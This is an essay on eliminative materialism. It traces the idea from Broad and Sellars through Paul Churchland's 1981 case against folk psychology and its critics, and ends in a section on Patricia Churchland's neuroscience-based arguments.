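# Eliminative materialism about belief and desire, and Stephen Stich's retreat from it

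## The idea that belief belongs to a theory that could be false, 1925 to 1979

Eliminative materialism is the view that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily attribute to one another do not exist. Its best-known version, usually called just "eliminativism", holds that there are no beliefs or desires and never have been. Eliminativists compare belief with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. Chemists learned that phlogiston did not exist, not just that they had misdescribed it. From the late 1970s the philosophers Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and Stephen Stich argued that beliefs would probably turn out not to exist either. Stich later changed his mind because he came to doubt that the faults of everyday psychology could show this.

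Much depends on whether beliefs and desires exist. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, ask whether Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no wants and no thoughts, both answers are false, and so is any other answer that cites a want or a thought. Similarly, a therapist who tries to rid a patient of irrational beliefs is trying to remove something that doesn't exist. Jerry Fodor, one of eliminativism's main opponents, suggested that its truth might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

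### Explaining an action

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a man is asked why he walked to the fridge, and he answers that he is thirsty and that there is a drink in there. He is citing a desire to quench his thirst and a belief about how to do it. Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are mental states such as believing, desiring or fearing that something is the case. The words after "that" give the state's content, which is what the state is about. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and an English speaker today can believe the same thing, so the content does not depend on the language. Different attitudes can also have the same content, since a person can both believe and fear that it will rain. A belief is true if the world is the way its content describes, whereas the world has to change to fit a desire.

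The man's answer relies on a rough law that anyone who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. He wants a drink and believes that going to the fridge is the best way to get one, so the law predicts that he will tend to go. A stronger desire to stay on the couch could interfere and keep him there. Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for this everyday understanding of people in terms of beliefs, desires and similar states. People rely on it all day, mostly without noticing.

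In the first half of the twentieth century many philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, thought that a person's reason for an action makes sense of it or justifies it but does not cause it. Donald Davidson did the most to change this opinion, and by the start of the twenty-first century most philosophers took explanations by belief and desire to be causal. Eliminativists need these explanations to be causal, because otherwise it is hard to see how a discovery about the causes of behaviour could show that they are false.

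The causal reading also suggests an account of what a belief is. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. Perception and inference produce beliefs, which lead to further beliefs and, together with desires, to action. Anything that plays this role is a belief, whether it is made of neurons or something else. David Lewis made the idea precise in 1972, with a method summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*. The method is to collect the platitudes of folk psychology into one long sentence, T(belief, desire, …), replace every mental term with a variable, and assert that there are states x, y, … such that T(x, y, …). Belief is then whatever fills the place of x, at least approximately. Most functionalists think beliefs exist, but on this account there are no beliefs if nothing in people comes close to filling that place.

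Lewis's recipe treats common sense as a theory, and eliminativists start from this premise. The theory-theory is the view that folk psychology is an explanatory theory and that beliefs and desires are its posits, unobserved things that people suppose exist because they would explain what people do observe. Many philosophers who are sure that beliefs exist also accept this view. They can do so consistently because a posit can turn out to be real, as molecules did.

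It still seems odd to say that ordinary people apply a theory when they mention what a neighbour wants, since they do not think they are applying one and could not state it if asked. Stich and Ravenscroft trace the idea's appeal partly to cognitive scientists' habit of explaining a skill by supposing that the person has internalised rules they cannot recite, much as speakers of a language follow a grammar they cannot write down. They also warn that "folk psychology" has several meanings in the literature, and that on some of them it contains no claims. In that case it could not be false, and the eliminativist's argument would fail.

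The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that eliminativists don't need a theory, only the assumption that people have concepts of mental states and that these concepts attribute certain properties to the states. That seems right, but it leaves open which properties the concept of belief attributes. An eliminativist who gets those properties wrong will have refuted something nobody was committed to.

### Three claims that need separating

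The claim that folk psychology is badly wrong differs from the claim that a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs, and both differ from the claim that beliefs do not exist. Only someone who holds the last of these is an eliminativist in the sense that made the view notorious. Yet Stich and Ravenscroft observe that writers on both sides often proceed as if the errors of folk psychology were enough to establish that there are no beliefs. Sometimes these writers seem to argue from the errors to a psychology without beliefs, and from there to the non-existence of beliefs, but explicit arguments for that last step "are not easy to find". *Eliminative Materialism*, a short encyclopedia entry by Stich, adds that several authors think the premises fail to support even the modest conclusion about science.

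If there are no beliefs, a mature science should not invoke them. But a science can also have no use for a category whose members do exist. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which depends on what gardeners happen to dislike and cuts across the real kinds of plant, yet weeds exist. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that emotion is a category of this sort, because the word covers automatic reactions such as fear, slower states such as jealousy, and socially constructed states, and different mechanisms probably underlie them. Dropping a category from science because its members are too varied, without denying that they exist, is called kind dissolution. Some philosophers also call this eliminativism. William Ramsey, who wrote the Stanford entry, argues in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) that they should not, and the confusion it invites is a good reason to agree with him.

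Showing that a theory is mistaken does not show that the things it describes do not exist, either. People once had a badly mistaken theory of light. When physicists replaced it with the theory of electromagnetic radiation, they gave up much of what their predecessors had thought, but they concluded that light was a form of electromagnetic radiation, not that it did not exist. People also used to explain some bizarre behaviour by demonic possession, which doctors now explain by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders. In this case, nothing in the modern account is enough like a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers to be identified as a demon, so people concluded that demons do not exist.

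In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt distinguished conservative changes of theory, which keep the old theory's entities, often with heavy revision, as happened with light, from radical changes, which drop them, as happened with demons. The old theory was false in both cases, so pointing out that folk psychology is false cannot settle which sort of change it faces. An eliminativist has to argue that belief will be dropped as demons were, and this requires an account of how wrong a theory can be about a thing and still be about it. Demons and light are clear cases by common sense, but common sense provides no rule for the cases in between. Stich's later retreat from eliminativism began from the difficulty of finding such a rule in a theory of reference.

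The same distinction separates elimination from reduction. A reductive materialist expects beliefs to turn out to be brain states, just as light turned out to be radiation, and so thinks that beliefs exist. An eliminative materialist thinks that nothing in the brain will fit the description of a belief. Eliminativists agree with dualists that beliefs are not brain states, but they conclude that beliefs do not exist, whereas dualists conclude that beliefs are non-physical.

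### From Broad to Savitt

Philosophers took a long time to make this idea clear. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave an early statement of it, and an early dismissal, in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), which sorted the possible theories of mind and matter into seventeen types. He called a characteristic "delusive" if it seems to apply to something but applies to nothing. He gave the name "Pure Materialism" to the theory that matter is fundamental and mentality delusive, and he dismissed it in a few lines. If mentality is delusive, he argued, then people misperceive or misjudge something to have it. But a misjudgment is a judgment, and a judgment is a mental event, so mentality exists.

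Critics of eliminativism have revived this argument many times. But it works only if "misjudgment" is the right description of what has gone wrong, which an eliminativist who expects a better vocabulary for error would not grant. Broad was also confident because, as he insisted against the behaviourists of his day, people are immediately aware of their own experiences and so do not have to treat them as hypothetical causes of behaviour.

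Wilfrid Sellars attacked the second ground in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) with a story about imaginary ancestors whose language describes only public objects and public behaviour. They can say what one another's utterances mean and whether they are true, but they have no words for thoughts. One of them, a genius called Jones, notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. He proposes that inner episodes cause such behaviour, and he models these episodes on audible speech. When a hungry person says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones holds that the real cause of the eating is an inner utterance of the same sentence. Since speech is about things, he supposes that the inner episodes are too. He adds that the model has limits, and that the episodes are not movements of a hidden tongue.

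Jones's neighbours first apply the theory to each other, using behaviour as evidence, and then apply it to themselves in the same way. Finally Jones trains them, by applauding when they are right and frowning when they are wrong, to say "I am thinking that such-and-such" without watching their own behaviour. They now seem to have direct access to their own minds, but they report what they find in the vocabulary of a theory.

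Jones is fictional, but the point of his story is that if it were true, people would talk about their thoughts much as they do now, and that talk would still be fallible. Sellars compared the inner episodes with molecules in a gas. An inference to them can be wrong on a given occasion, and so can a report that someone has been trained to make. Stich and Ravenscroft go further, suggesting that Jones's theory itself could be false. Somebody might find a better explanation of behaviour that uses no inner states modelled on speech, and in that case every report of a thought would be false.

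Sellars drew no such conclusion. He took the framework of thoughts to be broadly correct, and he wrote that it would be "incorrect" to say outright that concepts of inner episodes are theoretical; he used the contrast between theory and observation only to clarify them. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, accuses later eliminativists of misreading the story. He accepts that Jones's theory is empirical and so might be false. But he argues that a person who says "I believe that snow is white" is normally talking about snow, and only in special cases is offering a theoretical judgment about his or her own mind. This is a persuasive reading of Sellars, but it leaves open the possibility that eliminativists needed from him, that a whole way of describing the mind could be mistaken, however natural it feels.

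In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine was willing to do without mental states: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He then asked whether a physicalist who does this is denying that there is pain or saying what pain is, and answered that the difference is "unreal". He compared the case to ordered pairs in mathematics. Mathematicians require only that if ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩, then x = z and y = w. The set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this requirement, and so do many other constructions. Quine thought it made no difference whether someone who adopts that set has explained what ordered pairs are or shown how to do without them. That is easy to accept for ordered pairs, because one short condition covers everything anyone wants from them. But people disagree about what conditions belief must meet, and the difference between keeping belief and dropping it seems real to someone asking why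 Lincoln signed.

In 1963 Paul Feyerabend, better known as a philosopher of science, argued that the ordinary notion of a mental process is the notion of something non-physical. If he is right, any materialist must deny that there are mental processes as common sense understands them, and needs no further argument for elimination. A functionalist will reject his premise about the ordinary notion, because a causal role can be specified without saying what fills it. Historians disagree about whether Feyerabend belongs in the history of eliminativism, and one 2021 chapter is titled *Feyerabend Never Was an Eliminative Materialist*.

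Richard Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, made the problem easier to see. He compared talk of sensations with talk of demons and suggested that people could in principle stop using both. Yet he offered this "disappearance" view as a form of the identity theory, according to which sensations are brain processes. He seemed to be saying both that there are no sensations and that sensations are brain processes. But if sensations are brain processes, and those processes exist, then sensations exist.

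James Cornman, a critic, named the position in *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations* (1968). He read Rorty as holding that the word "sensation" refers to brain states in roughly the way that "Zeus's thunderbolts" refers to electrical discharges. On that reading, it is hard to see what Rorty was eliminating beyond a word. In 1972, William Lycan and George Pappas argued that nobody can be both an eliminative materialist, who says that mental terms refer to nothing real, and a materialist of the familiar reductive kind, who says that they refer to states of the brain, about the same states. Two years later, Savitt explained the difference between the two views by contrasting conservative and radical change.

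Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, doubts that this was progress. He argues that Quine and Rorty had seen the difference between reducing and eliminating, and had denied that it mattered. On his reading, early eliminativism was methodological advice to revise, replace or retire psychological categories as science gives reason to, and to leave questions of existence until the results are in. He may well be right about Quine and Rorty. But most people who believe in beliefs could accept that advice, and it does not amount to the claim that beliefs do not exist. Anyone who makes that claim still needs to argue that the change will be radical.

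Nearly all of this early debate was about sensations. Rorty limited his thesis to "sensations (not thoughts)". The eliminativism of the 1960s, as Lycan describes it, held that nobody has ever had a sensation, and it won few converts. One reason for the resistance, which Cornman had given, was that people experience their sensations directly rather than positing them. The objection has much less force against belief. A person can't help noticing a toothache, but can believe something for decades without ever thinking of it, and others may detect the belief first. If any mental states are posits, beliefs are good candidates. Paul Churchland, who counted Sellars among his intellectual ancestors in a 1979 book, explicitly targeted belief and desire in a 1981 paper.

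## Paul Churchland's case against folk psychology, 1981

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) wrote that sensations and feelings, which had once looked like the main obstacle to materialism, were becoming less of one. He said that opponents of materialism now relied instead on belief and desire, which they thought neuroscience could neither explain nor do without. Churchland answered them by arguing that belief and desire belong to an everyday theory, folk psychology, which may be so defective that neuroscientists will end up replacing it. The paper is best known for three charges against folk psychology. Because these are charges against a theory, he first had to show that folk psychology is one.

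### "Believes that p" and "has a mass of n"

Churchland starts from the form of some ordinary phrases. "Has a mass of n kilograms" describes nothing until someone puts a number in place of n, and "believes that p" describes nobody until someone puts a sentence in place of p. He calls the physicist's phrases "numerical attitudes". They are useful because physicists can state laws with them that exploit relations between numbers: divide the net force on a body by its mass, and the result is its acceleration. Folk psychology has laws of the same form, he argues, except that they exploit logical relations between propositions. He compares one of them with the classical gas law. Put into words, the two laws are:

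- For any x, if x has pressure P, volume V and quantity μ, then, barring very high pressure or density, x has a temperature of PV/μR (where R is a constant).
- For any x, if x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, x believes that q.

If one mole of gas has a pressure of 101,325 pascals and a volume of 0.0224 cubic metres, the gas law gives its temperature as about 273 kelvins. Similarly, if a woman believes that today is Sunday, and that if today is Sunday the bank is shut, we can use the law of inference to predict that she believes the bank is shut. We apply the gas law by division and the law of inference by logical inference, but both give us a claim about something concrete.

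Churchland gives several more laws of this kind. Someone who fears that p wants p not to be true. Someone who hopes that p, and discovers that p, is pleased. He also restates the law about wanting a drink and going to the fridge more carefully, with exceptions for people who have conflicting desires or prefer another way to get what they want. He thought the parallel with physics was so obvious that it was "a major mystery" why philosophers had taken until the late twentieth century to see it.

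If Churchland is right, some old problems look easier, including how anyone can know that other people have minds. He treats "she believes the bank is shut" as an explanatory hypothesis, which is credible if it predicts her behaviour better than rival hypotheses do. A Martian with a quite different psychology could attribute beliefs to human beings on the same grounds, without generalising from its own case. Introspection also loses its authority, because a person's report of a belief can be no better than the theory behind it, as in Sellars's story of Jones. A person could be certain of such a report and still be wrong, just as people in antiquity were certain, on looking up, that a sphere of stars turned around them every day.

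Churchland also hoped to explain why mental states are about things, which many philosophers thought no merely physical state could be. On his account, a belief involves a proposition in the way that a mass involves a number, so there is nothing mysterious about it. This analogy is inadequate because a mass of five kilograms isn't about the number five and can't be mistaken, whereas a belief can be false. The gas law and the laws of folk psychology also differ in how they handle exceptions. Physicists can measure the very high pressures and densities at which the gas law fails, and they have a further theory of why it fails there. "Confusion, distraction and so on" is an open list, and folk psychology gives little guidance about what belongs on it. Still, rough laws are laws of a sort, and the parallel shows that talk of belief can have the form of a theory.

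Two of Churchland's most direct critics, Horgan and Woodward, agreed in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (1985) that folk psychology is a theory that posits causes of behaviour. But they divided it into a set of principles and an "existential thesis" that people generally do have the beliefs and desires others attribute to them. The principles are conditionals. "If x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then x believes that q" would be trivially true if nobody believed anything, just as "all unicorns have one horn" is trivially true. So an eliminativist has to attack the existential thesis, and finding fault with the principles helps only if it undermines that thesis.

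Churchland's paper relies on a view about meaning to get from the claim that folk psychology is false to the claim that there are no beliefs. He holds that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the network of laws in which it figures. If the laws for "belief" are wrong enough, then the word describes nothing that exists. He doesn't say how many of the laws would have to fail, or which ones.

### What folk psychology leaves unexplained

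Churchland argues that folk psychology does not explain what sleep is or what it does, though people spend a third of their lives asleep. He says it also fails to explain mental illness, creative imagination and differences in intelligence. It cannot explain how a fielder catches a ball on the run, how people see a three-dimensional image from slightly different flat patterns on the two retinas, why perceptual illusions occur, or how memory retrieves a relevant fact so fast.

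Churchland thought learning was especially hard for folk psychology to explain. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and rearranging propositional attitudes. But a child first has to learn how to form, store and manipulate a rich set of such attitudes, and this learning can't consist in using a skill the child doesn't yet have. Infants learn before they speak, and animals learn without ever speaking, so folk psychology seems unable even to address most of the learning in nature. Churchland noted that one possible solution was Fodor's 1975 language of thought hypothesis, which held that thinking operates on inner symbols with sentence-like structure. Fodor also proposed that this inner language is innate, in which case infants have the required medium from birth. Churchland did not think the solution justified such a large claim about what newborn brains contain.

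A theory can be incomplete without being false, as defenders of folk psychology usually reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Churchland had already granted this. He wrote that folk psychology's failures do not yet show it to be false, but that they do show it to be "highly superficial". He also suggested that some of its apparent success may come from people applying it selectively and stretching their interpretations to fit.

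Horgan and Woodward reply, more convincingly, that nobody can say in advance what a theory ought to explain. The early study of optics progressed more slowly because people demanded that a theory of light also explain facts that belong to the physiology and psychology of vision. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to explain why metals are shiny by the same factors that explained how metals form compounds. Lavoisier's chemistry dealt only with the compounds, and critics at first held this against it. People use folk psychology mainly to explain common human actions, and sleep or throwing a snowball may need an entirely different kind of explanation. Clark similarly writes in *Dealing in Futures* that these failures are "of uncertain import" because people perhaps never meant everyday talk of belief to explain learning and conceptual change.

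That answers the snowball example and probably the sleep example. Memory and learning are harder to set aside, because people do use folk psychology to talk about them. Remembering that the bank is shut is a propositional attitude, and so is having learned it. A theory of belief that doesn't explain how creatures become able to believe leaves out something central. Such an omission need not refute the theory, though. Natural selection depends on heredity, which Darwin could not correctly explain, and the biologists who later explained it kept natural selection.

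Horgan and Woodward also argue that the gap is smaller than it looks. Folk psychology may explain little about perception, memory and learning, but cognitive psychologists' detailed theories of all three use concepts "recognizably like" belief, desire and judgment. How much this helps depends on how close the likeness is, because if the states in these theories differ enough from beliefs, the theories' success is evidence for a successor to folk psychology.

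### Twenty-five centuries of stagnation

People once used folk psychology to explain much more than they do now. In many early cultures they explained the wind by its anger, the moon by its jealousy and the sea by its fury, and they meant this literally, since they made sacrifices to change the gods' moods. Churchland reckons that people have confined such explanations to human beings and the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years, and he sees no progress even there. The Greeks had essentially the same folk psychology as people today, and Sophocles could explain human behaviour in its terms about as well as anyone can now. A perfect theory would not need to change, but folk psychology can't explain a long list of phenomena. Churchland says that it has been a "degenerating" research programme for millennia, using the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for a programme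 whose supporters stop discovering anything new with it.

The fact that people gradually stopped explaining the wind and the sea by moods is weak evidence against folk psychology. They kept explaining their neighbours that way, and one natural explanation is that it worked for neighbours.

Horgan and Woodward deny that folk psychology has stagnated. They conjecture that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more likely to explain actions by a person's enduring character, while people in the twentieth century more often cited the situation. They invite a comparison of Jane Austen's novels with John Barth's, and cite work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross as evidence that situational explanations are more accurate. People also now accept that beliefs and motives can be unconscious. These examples do little to weaken Churchland's argument. Two novelists are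 a small sample, and character traits are not propositional attitudes. Unconscious belief is a better example because it changes what people take a belief to be, but it doesn't change the laws of inference and action he describes.

Psychologists have also built on folk psychology. Horgan and Woodward point to theories with belief-like and desire-like states that have led to surprising predictions, which experiments confirmed. Churchland had counted folk psychology's slow progress against such theories too. Horgan and Woodward compare this to rejecting any physics that uses central forces because ordinary notions of pushing and pulling have not advanced.

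Their most effective point is that people use folk psychology to find the causes of particular events, not to discover new laws. Someone who wonders why a neighbour slammed the door wants to know what caused that one event, as a detective or historian would. People have judged for thousands of years that the rock broke the pot and that the camel died for lack of water. These judgments belong to no progressive research programme, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are probably false. Churchland showed that folk psychology has the logical form of a scientific theory, but it doesn't follow that anyone has been trying to improve it as scientists try to improve their theories. If nobody has, its failure to improve is weak evidence that it is false.

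The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a related argument to the Churchlands: folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all turned out to be radically mistaken, and the mind is harder to understand than any of their subjects, so folk psychology is very unlikely to be the exception. Churchland's 1981 examples include the old beliefs that weight is an intrinsic feature of a body and that a moving object left to itself soon comes to rest. Both beliefs are false, but bodies do have weight and objects do move. The record gives reason to expect serious errors in folk psychology, but many of these changes of theory were conservative, as with light.

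### Isolation from the other sciences

Churchland thought folk psychology's greatest weakness was its poor fit with what scientists already know. Scientists can give a connected account of human beings that runs from particle physics through chemistry and evolutionary theory to physiology and neuroscience. The account is far from complete, but parts of it already explain sensory input, neural activity and the control of movement. Belief and desire are not part of it, and Churchland wrote that the categories of folk psychology "stand magnificently alone", with no visible prospect of being reduced to anything in the larger body of science. He thought alchemy must have looked similar while chemistry was taking shape, as must the idea of a vital force while organic chemistry advanced.

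Horgan and Woodward take this to be his main argument, and they begin by asking what reduction would require. Churchland had described the ideal case in a 1979 book. Scientists find rules, often called bridge laws, that match each term of the old theory with an expression in the new one, so that the old theory's central principles become theorems of the new. In a standard example, physicists derive the gas law by matching a gas's temperature with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Horgan and Woodward agree that belief is unlikely to reduce this neatly. People did not develop folk psychology with twentieth-century science in mind, and if Martians with an entirely different chemistry could also have beliefs, no single physical description would cover both humans and Martians.

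Horgan and Woodward deny that anything follows about whether beliefs exist. Donald Davidson had defended anomalous monism, the view that every particular mental event is identical with some particular brain event, although no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. On this view, if a woman and her husband both believe that the bank is shut, each belief is a state of that person's neurons, and the two states need have nothing in common that a neuroscientist could describe. Both beliefs would still exist, and both could cause their owners to stay at home. Horgan and Woodward call it "very odd" that Churchland never mentions such an influential position, and they conclude that his argument is fallacious.

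*What Price Neurophilosophy?* reaches the same conclusion with an example from biology. Classical genetics, the study of how traits pass from parents to offspring, has not been reduced to molecular genetics, but that is no reason to eliminate it. Likewise, a failure to reduce folk psychology to neuroscience would not by itself be a reason to eliminate belief.

These replies correctly show that "irreducible" does not imply "false", but Churchland didn't quite argue from one to the other. He knew that a theory could be both irreducible and true, since he listed functionalism among the positions on which folk psychology is both. He argued that a theory which explains little, has not improved and connects with nothing else is a poor bet. He concluded only that any such theory must count as "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and that the facts required people only to take the possibility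 seriously. He allowed that a successful reduction might still come.

A conclusion that weak is hard to object to, but it falls far short of "there are no beliefs". The replies weaken the case even for the modest version, because the charge of stagnation mostly fails and the charge of explanatory failure now applies only to memory and learning. Folk psychology is still isolated from the other sciences, but Horgan and Woodward explain how beliefs could exist anyway. They concede that some discoveries would count against beliefs, such as finding that a radical form of behaviourism is the correct psychology. As reason to think that beliefs do exist, most defenders cite how well people predict one another.

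### The defence of alchemy

Functionalists explained folk psychology's isolation from neuroscience by arguing that many different materials could play the causal role of a belief. If so, there is no reason to expect the category of belief to match any category in neuroscience, because it is more abstract and describes something that a human being, a Martian and a suitable machine might share. Churchland thought this explanation was much too convenient, and he told a story to show why.

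Some alchemists held that four spirits, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, give materials their properties. Mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt, and any metal was mainly a blend of mercury and sulphur. Chemists discarded the spirits. But suppose the theory had survived as common sense until Lavoisier and Dalton arrived with their elements and atoms, and an alchemist had then defended it by arguing that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. On this defence, a material is in that state if it tends to reflect light, to liquefy when heated and to combine with other matter in the same state. Materials made of quite different particles can meet this condition, so the alchemist concludes that alchemy describes a level of organisation that the chemistry of particles leaves out. The alchemist grants that the theory may need some revision, but holds that no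 discovery about particles could refute it. Alchemists could even claim to know several ways of making gold, if "gold" means anything that shows enough of gold's outward behaviour.

The defence sounds reasonable but protects a terrible theory. Churchland adds that people could defend phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine in the same way. If folklore had credited people with a quite different and crazy set of inner states, a functionalist could have called those states abstract and irreducible too. So being able to describe belief as an abstract state is no evidence that beliefs exist. The same point limits the support Horgan and Woodward can draw from Davidson, since a believer in demons could say that every case of possession is identical with some event in the brain.

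Churchland accepted that the correct theory of cognition might be functional, explaining minds by their organisation. But he claimed that this theory would resemble folk psychology only about as much as modern chemistry resembles the alchemy of the four spirits.

In the middle of this argument, Churchland compared the search for artificial gold with the search for artificial intelligence. He thought both aims worthy. Nuclear physicists can now make real gold, in submicroscopic amounts, and he expected people to make real intelligence eventually. But the alchemists had gone about it the wrong way, by trying to reproduce the outward properties of gold one after another. Churchland suspected that researchers who reproduced the outward signs of intelligence might be making the same mistake, and might first have to discover the underlying natural kind that produces all the signs together.

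Churchland's alchemy story damages functionalism less than he supposed. Once the alchemist redefines being ensouled by mercury as shining, melting and combining in certain ways, the state exists, because plenty of materials do those things. It groups materials badly and explains almost nothing, but that is a reason to stop treating it as a kind, not to deny that it exists. A functionalist about belief also makes a riskier claim than the alchemist does. The redefined "mercury" no longer causes the shining, because it partly consists in the shining. A belief is supposed to be an inner state that causes behaviour, and scientists could discover that people have no inner states with the right causes and effects.

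So the argument works best against philosophers who treat the causal roles as a specification that people must meet, just as a device must catch mice to count as a mousetrap. If it doesn't, the fault lies with the device. Churchland acknowledged that Fodor was not one of these philosophers, because Fodor thought it an empirical question which functional description fits human beings best. Against Fodor, Churchland had to argue that the best description will look nothing like folk psychology, and the story of the alchemists gives no reason to expect that.

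### Folk psychology as a standard of rationality

Some philosophers, of whom Daniel Dennett was the best known, held that folk psychology is mainly an ideal of how a rational being forms beliefs and acts on them, rather than a description. On this view, people's lapses don't refute the ideal any more than bad sums refute arithmetic, and a description of how neurons work could never replace it, because rationality is a matter of how beliefs and desires fit together.

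Churchland answered by comparing the law of inference with the gas law. The gas law depends on arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody thinks it prescribes how gases ought to behave. The law of inference depends on logical relations between propositions, which are just as much a matter of abstract fact. It seems to be a norm only because people value the pattern it describes, and they don't value every pattern in folk psychology. One of his laws, which nobody regards as an ideal, is that people who want something to be true with all their heart and learn that it isn't will be shattered, unless they have unusual strength of character.

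Churchland added that folk psychology's conception of rationality is too limited to be an ideal, and much weaker than the reasoning scientists have done. So its failures are unlikely to come from people falling short of its standard. He also doubted that a better standard should be framed in terms of propositions. People learn language late, using brains that evolved for many other purposes and that could already perceive and act. If speech is a minor and recent skill, he argued, there is no reason to model all thinking on it or define good thinking in terms of it. He concluded that eliminativists could keep their norms and restate them once neuroscientists had found out what there is to evaluate.

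Churchland's comparison with the gas law answers the claim that logic makes folk psychology normative, but a defender can point to a difference between the two kinds of law. A gas at high pressure that departs from the gas law still has a temperature, which a thermometer can measure. But suppose a man insists that today is Sunday and that the bank is shut on Sundays, yet keeps denying, with no sign of confusion, that the bank is shut today. His listeners will begin to doubt that he believes what he says, or that he understands it. Having beliefs at all seems to require some rationality, and nothing similar is true of gases and temperature.

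### Three successors to belief

Many people find it impossible to imagine doing without belief, and in the last part of the paper Churchland tried to make it easier with three stories about the future. He admitted that they lacked "actual substance". (He also replied briefly to the charge that eliminativism refutes itself.)

Noam Chomsky's thesis is that human brains contain innate structures specifically for language. One of the stories supposes instead that these structures evolved to organise perception, and that language uses only a small part of what they can do. Researchers who understood them could design a much more powerful system of communication. Its strings, which Churchland calls "übersatzen", would be neither true nor false, and nothing like entailment would hold between them. Children could learn the system, and within two generations everyone would use it. People would then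 attribute "übersatzenal attitudes" to one another instead of propositional attitudes.

In another of Churchland's stories, people communicate without language. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Even if each fibre carried only one bit a second, together they would carry at least 200 million, whereas spoken English carries fewer than 500. People born without these fibres show little or no deficit, which suggested to Churchland that the two halves learn to use whatever connections they have. Two separate brains might learn to do the same if surgeons gave each an implant that turned neural activity into microwaves and back. He imagined what this could do for hockey teams and ballet companies. People would understand one another as the right half of a brain understands the left, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally!" Speech might disappear,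 and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity.

Both stories describe changes in what people do. If everyone's great-grandchildren stopped speaking and linked their brains by microwave, it would not follow that Lincoln had no beliefs in 1863. Scientists could show that only by discovering something about people as they are now, as they do in the remaining story.

Churchland imagines neuroscientists finding that the state of a brain at any moment is best described as a set of "solids" in an abstract space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the solids move and affect one another. The theory gives excellent short-term predictions of behaviour, covers learning, mental illness and differences in intelligence, and applies to every animal with a brain. A sentence that someone confidently accepts is a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, produced by the brain's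 language areas. Churchland compares it with a shadow on the wall of Plato's cave. A tin can casts a round shadow from one angle and a rectangular one from another, and a ball can cast the same round shadow as the can. Similarly, a sentence carries enough information about the state behind it to be useful in conversation, but leaves most of that state out. Because the laws of thought hold between the solids and no comparable laws hold between the projections, there are no law-governed states of the kind that folk psychology describes, although people might go on talking about beliefs out of habit. Churchland later replaced this sketch with a more definite proposal, in which the states are patterns of activity across large populations of neurons.

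He says this outcome "may fairly be counted" as elimination. But casting a round shadow is a real property, and both the can and the ball have it. A defender of belief could say that believing that the bank is shut means being in any state that projects onto the sentence "the bank is shut". People would then have beliefs, though a science of the brain might have little use for the category.

Clark gives a reason to prefer this reading. Someone who says that Pepa believes the sun will shine uses a sentence to describe her, but people also use sentences to describe how proteins fold, and nobody infers that proteins contain sentences. He argues that the description commits the speaker at most to one or more inner states that affect what Pepa does and somehow support this content, and he doubts that it commits the speaker even to that. He thinks people who attribute a belief are commenting on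 a whole person's skills and likely responses, which may depend on many processes that look nothing like language. If Clark is right, neuroscientists could confirm everything in Churchland's story about the solids, and Pepa would still believe that the sun will shine.

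## Patricia Churchland's argument from the brain and the proposed replacement for belief, 1978 to 2012

Paul Churchland's 1981 stories about the future were vague about what neuroscientists would find in place of beliefs. He and Patricia Churchland, his wife and frequent co-author, spent the next three decades working out a more definite answer. According to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), from about 1986 she concentrated on neurobiology and he on artificial neural networks. Their main opponent was Jerry Fodor, who held that people and animals think in inner sentences.

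### Rats, infants and inner sentences

Fodor's 1975 case for a language of thought relied on an argument about how children learn words. To learn "chair", he argued, a child has to guess what the word applies to and then test the guess. But a child can't frame the right guess without an inner symbol that already applies to chairs. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a first language without already having an inner language that can express as much, so children must be born with one. He also concluded that any concept they acquire later must be a combination of innate ones.

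Patricia Churchland attacked this argument in a 1978 paper, *Fodor on Language Learning*. In Clark's summary, she objects that people seem to develop really new ways of representing the world, and that crediting evolution with all of them only postpones the question of where they came from. Clark thinks neural networks later strengthened her case. A network learns through many small changes to the strengths of its connections, without making guesses, and can develop inner categories that nobody built into it. He admits that the usual training methods are biologically unrealistic, but they show that learning need not consist of testing guesses in a fixed inner language.

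Patricia Churchland gave a reason to doubt that there are inner sentences in an interview with Bruno Mölder, *Neuroscience Is Relevant for Philosophy* (2015), where she credited the basic point to Paul Churchland. Most philosophers, she said, had taken a belief to be a brain state that stands in some relation to a sentence. But a rat knows where home is and has no language, so its knowledge can't be a relation between its brain and a piece of its language. Neuroscientists have found "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, each of which responds to a particular place, both when the rat is there and when it is resting and rehearsing the route. Together with "grid cells" in a neighbouring region, they seem to give the rat something more like a map than a description.

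Fodor could reply that his inner language was never a spoken one, so the rat's inability to speak is no evidence against it. The place cells are a better objection because they are evidence about the form of the representation. But they count against the existence of beliefs only if beliefs have to be sentences in the head, and Clark had used his example of Pepa to argue that they do not.

### Two sciences that correct each other

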